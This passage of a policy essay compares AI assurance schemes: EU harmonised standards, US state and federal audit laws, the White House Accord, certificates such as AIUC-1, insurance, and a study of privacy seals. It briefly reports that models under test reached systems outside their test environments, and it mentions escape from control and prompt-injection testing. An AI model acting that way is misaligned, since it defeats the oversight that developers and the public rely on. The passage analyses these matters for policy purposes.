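EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to appear. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

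CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard specifies how providers of AI systems in any sector should set up, run and maintain their quality management. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* catalogue classifies it under management systems. As a management-system standard, it sets no pass mark for the product. Two sellers of tools for hiring nurses could both follow it, set recall targets of 72% and 95%, and document their reasons equally well. An auditor would find both quality systems in order, but one tool would miss more than five times as many good nurses as the other.

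Good procedures still help. One company the ICO audited may have trained and tested its tool on the same data. It might have noticed the mistake if someone had been responsible for keeping training and test data separate. But orderly paperwork can hide a bad product, as regulators learned from the French breast implants that a notified body had failed to stop.

A company can't use a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's quality-management duty. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for that purpose because it and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own goals. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified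 applicants may pose a serious risk to them but little risk to its seller's goals.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for requirements that concern the product, not the competence of its maker. A quality-management standard can hardly meet the second criterion, because it supports a duty that falls on the company. Product tests have to come from the remaining standards, none of which had been finished by July 2026.

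Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports the status of the draft standards on 10 July. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and terminology were open for public comment, with the last comment period ending on 20 August. The committee was working through comments on computer vision before a new vote. Drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, and Danish Standards expected public comment on them to start in September. The report does not mention the standard on accuracy and robustness, which a provider would need most when choosing a pass mark.

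EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by about the end of August 2027 for them to be cited by the time the first duties begin. Even then, a provider would have no time to redesign a product that failed to meet the standards.

### Who writes the standards

The people who draft a harmonised standard have considerable influence, since the standard can determine in practice what the law requires. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the drafters. It argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. It wanted the committee to publish its members' affiliations, its minutes and its working documents, and consultants to name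 the clients they represent.

The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* summarises a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, in which 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16% academia and 9% civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The counts may categorise people differently. For example, a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because the questionnaire's results are on a restricted platform and the committee's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

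CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Trade unions, consumers, small businesses and environmental groups have representatives on the committee, partly funded by the EU. The small-business association chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

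The legal dispute is over when a standard becomes law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that their drafting should be open too. The European Commission answers that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It adds that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026 European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

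The Commission also opposes applying the rules for its own expert groups to the standards committees, because the rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. A standard written without anyone who builds AI systems would probably be unworkable, but a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. The commercial argument against publication is stronger for the drafts than for a list of employers, which CEN and CENELEC do not sell.

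Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work, and the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after its citation. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, which her office announced two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

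The Commission's February reply answered the complaint, not these suggestions, and the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to adopt them. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, which can catch a standard that contradicts the law. That review is less suited to revealing why a committee chose one lawful test over a stricter one, because the Commission does not decide a standard's technical content. Minutes and affiliations would help explain such choices, especially for the standard on bias, where the choice of metric can determine which applicants a hiring tool may reject.

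## American laws and pledges requiring outside audits

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so states have written their own rules. California, New York and Illinois require the companies with the most capable models to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires those companies to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. California has set rules for auditors but does not require AI developers to use auditors. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would voluntarily bring in auditors.

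### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer's own framework

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act requires outside audits of large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the California and New York laws use the same two thresholds but require no audit.

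The Act covers only catastrophic risk, so its audits would not address a hospital's concerns about its hiring tool. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

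From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework and retain an auditor. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the use of outside assessors. The developer decides what to promise on each. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, explains any material deviation, and assesses whether the people responsible for safety have real authority.

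Suppose a company promises in its framework to test how much each new model helps with biological weapons and to hold back any that scores above 60%. An auditor could find that the company skipped the test or released a model that scored 65%. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% was a sensible limit, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, but needs no licence. It can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes and copies. This protects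 secrets, but makes it hard for the auditor to return to a file if doubts arise later, or for anyone else to check the audit. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to run its own tests on a model.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must normally explain what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives them an explicit right to the full report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain it sometimes, because they exempted any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general could probably demand the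 full report in a lawsuit, but would first have to decide from the redacted copy whether to sue.

In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 3% of turnover, would cost the same company $600 million. The Illinois penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. A company can later drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

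### California: rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, expressly does not require any developer to hire an assessor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

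SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state therefore sets the criteria for assessors, who propose the tests. If the agency's criteria cover saturated or contaminated benchmarks, it could reject an applicant that relies on one. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading statements and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

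The bill's early drafts were much more ambitious than the final law. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft replaced the attorney general's role with a state commission on AI safety. The final law creates no commission and no presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

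The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by describing its services, procedures, standards and any accreditations. The agency does not have to test an auditor's competence first, so registration falls well short of accreditation. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to respond or correct the problem.

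AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than SB 813. Auditors may not assess their own work, and may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead.

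The audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. An auditor who was refused permission to test a model would have to record the refusal if it left such a gap. The report goes to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut is first trying a smaller programme, a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five outside bodies to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. According to the General Assembly's analysis, a second bill was to replace the original provisions with similar ones. That bill became law as *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, CBIA, the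 state's main business association, listed the pilot among its concerns about uncertainty for developers.

A pilot based on existing laws can't be stricter than those laws. Connecticut requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to tell applicants, but it does not require a bias audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The state does let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test.

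Virginia has only commissioned a study. The original bill would have created a licensing scheme for IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), but the final version instead has a legislative commission study whether one is feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the commission to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a scheme would cost. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. It makes sense to ask about measurement before licensing assessors, because a licence means little if assessors cannot reliably measure what the state wants them to check.

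### The federal draft and its licensed assessors

The Great American AI Act would go further than Illinois by requiring assessors to judge the framework itself. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards body. The IVO would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the earlier example, the IVO could object that a 60% threshold was too high.

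Applying the draft would require a test for what is "acceptable". The draft defines the phrase and would let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence for using obsolete methods or losing its independence. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current $15 million.

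Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. The IVO would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorneys general. It would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model it had audited. Immunity might persuade more firms to take on risky work, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The main remaining reason would be the threat of losing the licence.

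For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but it would leave in place state laws on the use of AI, product liability and civil rights. Trahan's office says the draft would turn the leading state safety laws, including Illinois's, into national standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. Attorneys general who opted in would receive all audit reports and other non-public information, so Illinois's attorney general could see more under the federal draft than the state's own Act explicitly guarantees.

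The Act has not become law. In late July 2026, DLA Piper described it as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate before introducing a bill. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new members take office in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text describes four layers of control:

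- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The original accord set no dates. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

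The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors are supposed to apply are due. In established auditing practice, the criteria are set before the audit begins. The published commitments also don't specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what it may see, whether it can test a model itself, or who will read its report, so a company could honour the pledge with either a thorough investigation or a short review of its paperwork.

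The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Illinois's Act could still give it some legal weight. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a large developer that falsely claimed its auditor had approved its safety controls might face a penalty.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Mandatory? | What the assessor examines | Who sets the criteria | Who picks the assessor | What is published | What follows a failure |
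|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | The state lists subjects; the developer sets thresholds | The developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks of an AI system | The IVO proposes tests; the state sets criteria for IVOs | The developer, if it wants one | The state's criteria for IVOs | No penalty for the developer; the IVO may lose its designation |
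| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | State law and industry standards | The audited company | Details of the auditor, not the audit | The auditor may lose its registration |
| Connecticut pilot | Trial programme | Compliance with state AI and privacy law | Those laws | The state approves up to five bodies | An evaluation of the pilot | Penalties under those laws |
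| Virginia study | No scheme yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The commission's findings | Undecided |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if enacted | Compliance, and whether the framework limits risk enough | Federal law, regulations and the IVO's judgement | The developer, from a licensed list | Framework and model reports; audits go to officials | Up to $1 million a day; injunctions |
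| White House Accord | No | Whether internal controls work | The companies | The company | Unspecified | No legal penalty |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, for covered hiring tools | Selection rates for different groups | The city, with no minimum ratio | The employer or seller | Audit summary | Fines for using an unaudited tool, but none for a poor ratio |

### What happened in New York City

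New York City's law is the only one in the table with a record of several years. After it took effect in July 2023, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices it requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, since they largely decide for themselves whether their tools "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The researchers call this ambiguous silence "null compliance".

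Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths warning level. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly, or employers with poor results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover them. Because employers judged for themselves whether they had to publish, the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The city had the power to investigate, but it missed nearly all the problems that the State Comptroller's team later found. If the city had found them, it could have asked the employers why they thought they were exempt.

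Illinois has avoided part of this problem by using revenue and computing power as criteria. These are more objective than "substantially assist", although outsiders can't easily check how much computing a company used. The state will also publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, so anyone can look for a missing audit report. Weak reports will be harder to find, because an auditor can cover everything the Act requires in a report and still have examined very little.

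### Who should be able to stop a model

No American law in the table lets an assessor stop the release of a model that fails an audit. Illinois bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The federal draft comes closest to allowing a release to be blocked, because it lets attorneys general seek injunctions, which a judge would have to grant.

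In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlines a law that would let the government step in earlier, by blocking risky training long before release. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

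The argument for a blocking power is that an audit report can arrive months after a model has caused harm, and a fine does not reverse the damage from a cyberattack. Models can also cause trouble before release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which a model under test reached systems outside its test environment. A power that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent those incidents.

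Opponents can reply that the tests are not good enough to justify such a power. Suppose that 2 in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and that a regulator's test catches 80% of those but fails 5% of the safe ones. It would block 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so about three in four blocks would be mistakes. The power would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model was more than about three times as bad as delaying a safe one. With losses on the scale defined in Illinois, that is easy to believe if the delay lasts a few weeks, but harder to believe if a shortage of qualified assessors delays the retest for a year.

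OpenAI's position has shifted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. In 2025 he told another hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei did not outline the law until November, so Altman's support was not an endorsement of a blocking power.

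Licensing assessors is a milder alternative to licensing models. Fathom, an advocacy group, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The bill originally offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification, which gave them an incentive to participate voluntarily. Trahan's office argues that private assessors can adapt faster than a federal regulator and use the same technology as the companies they assess.

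Under that bargain, developers could look for the most lenient certifier, and a certificate that was too easy to get would then make it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit. The original bill would have partly addressed this by having the attorney general review each certifier's plan before designating the certifier for three years, and by requiring certifiers to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. That could have worked with an attentive attorney general, but New York City's experience suggests that it is risky to rely on one office to notice problems.

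Civil-society critics say these schemes leave too much to the companies. Consumer Reports' criticism of New York City's law applies to Illinois in a different form, since a developer there cannot easily opt out but does write the promises that the auditor checks. Defenders of the Illinois approach can point out that legislators don't know which thresholds are right and that any they wrote into law would soon be out of date. The federal draft would let an IVO challenge the developer's thresholds, which seems better than fixing them in law or leaving them entirely to the company, provided the IVO can afford to lose the client.

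Other opponents want fewer rules of any kind. Trump told reporters in September that AI companies should police themselves. According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A company that can afford evaluators and lawyers may well gain if smaller rivals need them too. The $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois and in the federal draft addresses much of this objection, because it spares start-ups the cost of audits. A compulsory wait between models would also burden the leading company most.

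Sacks's charge is stronger regarding who writes the criteria. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for their own industry. California's working groups on standards for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies. But they must also include AI safety experts, and the state agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

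## What customers, insurers and public buyers demand

Illinois's audits will cover only the largest AI developers, and Europe's duties for hiring software have not yet begun. For most companies that sell AI, the first demand for evidence comes from a customer or insurer. A hospital's security team sends a questionnaire, a city lists the certificates bidders must hold in its tender, or an insurer asks on its application form how the company tests its models. The person reading the answers may have dozens of suppliers to assess and no training in machine learning, so they often accept a document with a familiar name. The supplier then has little reason to buy anything better than the cheapest document that person will accept.

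### Four documents a supplier can show

American business customers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over customer data, such as who can log in to a database. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a report can address security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If the hospital's hiring tool comes with a SOC 2 report, the hospital has some evidence that the seller protects applicants' data, but none about whether the tool ranks the right nurses first.

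Prices vary widely. SOC2Auditors, an online price guide, lists a start-up's Type I report at $12,000 to $20,000 and a large company's report from one of the Big Four accounting firms at $100,000 to more than $400,000. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* complains that newcomers, including individual accountants, offer reports at steep discounts. KPMG has an interest in saying so because it competes with them, but a customer who checks only that a report exists has no reason to care whether it came from a discount provider.

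ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its AI systems. Certificates normally last three years, with a check every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). The rules cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, and the certifier's liability and financing, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

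Better auditors make the certificate more reliable evidence about the company's management, but they still do not measure the product. The seller of the hiring tool could replace GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B, which showed the opposite racial bias in the tests by Gao and colleagues, and keep its certificate as long as it followed its own procedure for changes.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and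 safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up, takes unsafe actions or obeys instructions hidden in its input. Finally, an audit firm such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The AIUC-1 audit is annual, with technical retests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of what outside testers must look for in these retests, including bias, deception, angry responses and high-risk advice. This schedule suits AI much better than a three-year certificate.

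The seller still has a lot of control over what the testers see. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The seller could certify an agent that schedules interviews and sell the hospital one that ranks applicants. Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

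Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, argues that nobody can turn this certificate into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or does not. Attack results are harder to fake than paperwork. But if an agent withstood 3,000 independent attacks, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attacks succeed.

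The fourth document is a benchmark grade. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chat model prompts from twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy, and grades the model from "poor" to "excellent" by how often its answers are unsafe. Most of the grades are relative to a reference built from openly available models, so a "good" model is roughly as safe as the reference. For the top grade, a model must give unsafe answers to fewer than 1 prompt in 1,000.

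| Document | What the assessor examines | How long it lasts | What the hospital still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over customer data | Covers a past date or period; customers usually want a recent one | Whether the tool finds good nurses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | Three years, with yearly checks | How any one product performs |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent's safeguards and its response to attacks | Annual audit, quarterly retests | Anything outside the scope the seller chose |
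| AILuminate grade | A chat model's answers to hazardous prompts | Applies to the version tested | How the model behaves inside a hiring tool |

### When the tester also pays for the damage

Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to care whether a test is any good, because they pay when the product fails. Many ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so companies were unsure whether they were covered. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions. A quick decision would help, because a company that hopes its old policy covers AI has little reason to buy a new one and take the tests that come with it.

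AIUC sells such a policy, arranged through the Lloyd's of London market, and its certificate makes an agent eligible. Zeltser describes a conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps companies fix their gaps before it tests them, so it partly judges its own advice. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on a certified agent that caused claims.

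That is a better safeguard than a promise of impartiality, but its strength depends on how much of each loss falls on AIUC rather than on other underwriters. It also works only for harms that lead to a claim. Applicants whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects may never learn enough to make one.

### Boilers, wiring and language models

Insurance and inspection have worked well together before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several. More than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. In the United States, fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory in Chicago from 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers paid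 for fires caused by bad wiring, so lax testing would have cost them money.

Some of the conditions that made this work also apply to AI. Businesses that use agents want protection against losses, and a tester can find many common faults before they do damage. A customer-service agent that gives away refunds when a customer asks in the right way is a reasonable counterpart to a faulty boiler.

Other conditions that helped boiler insurance work are missing for AI. The owner of a boiler that exploded lost the boiler and perhaps the brewery, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Koivula and Tlaie therefore argue that insurance will encourage testing only if liability law makes developers pay for such harm. A boiler also changed little between inspections, and a technician could see its faults.

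The hardest part of insuring AI is that one failure can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent and it collects $15 million in premiums, there is only about a 5% chance that claims will exceed premiums. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same language model, and one fault would hit them all on the same day. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

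An insurer in that position would limit its cover or exclude AI, and certifying each business separately would not help much. A thorough test of the shared model would help, but only its developer can allow one. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for good tests of individual agents, whose mistakes are small and frequent, than for tests of the catastrophic risks that Illinois's law covers. Insurers have too few past claims to price those risks, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer can pay.

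### What governments ask of their suppliers

A government has more bargaining power than a single clinic, but it can waste that power on vague terms. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as a model card, which is the developer's own summary of a model and its test results. "Neutrality", like "appropriate accuracy" in Europe, needs a test and a pass mark, and if an agency asks only for the developer's documents, the developer chooses both.

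California has also tightened its terms, and StateScoop reports that companies seeking state contracts must address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. A supplier could address bias by testing its product on thousands of applicants or by writing a policy against it. The state would learn far more from the test, but the policy is cheaper, so a supplier that paid for the test could lose the contract on price.

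The British government has been more specific about cybersecurity. Since 2014 it has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. At the basic level, a supplier answers questions about its defences and an assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the systems. A public buyer can choose how strong the evidence must be by naming the level, and every bidder then faces the same cost.

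AI tenders could likewise use the graded assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They want government procurement rules to require audits of the most capable AI, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. They also want governments to require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for AIUC, which would gain from the insurance requirement, though according to the paper not every author endorses every claim.

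### The seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

Whether a voluntary seal helps buyers depends on who chooses to get one. In the late 1990s, websites began displaying privacy seals from TRUSTe, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined which sites had the seals, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail it received. It also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers to check for spyware.

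By these tests, 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites among the web's most visited (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without the seal. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones, but about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The gap shrank but remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

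TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither claim shows that TRUSTe rejected the right sites. A fairer objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore measured sites against what visitors probably thought the seal meant rather than its official meaning. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but readers can easily check the main result against the public counts.

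In this pattern, which economists call adverse selection, the offer attracts the people it was supposed to screen out. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, about TRUSTe's top fee. A famous shop that customers already trust might gain $5,000 in profit from displaying it, while an unknown shop that sells its customers' addresses might gain $20,000. If the certifier hardly checks, only the second shop has a reason to apply.

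The scheme can survive for years because reputations change slowly. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* explains that people who have seen a seal on dozens of honest sites will trust it on a dubious one. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and none of the 28 it had in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% of 1,467 members in 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman, who wrote the paper, had to judge the earlier members by how their sites behaved years later.

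TRUSTe also seldom acted against its members. It relied largely on sites' own statements and on user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. In the study, 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, a seal awarded at random would do that well about 7% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the result for TRUSTe. BBBOnLine's seal was probably the better of the two, but the closer checks made certification slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

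### Hundreds of reports with the same findings

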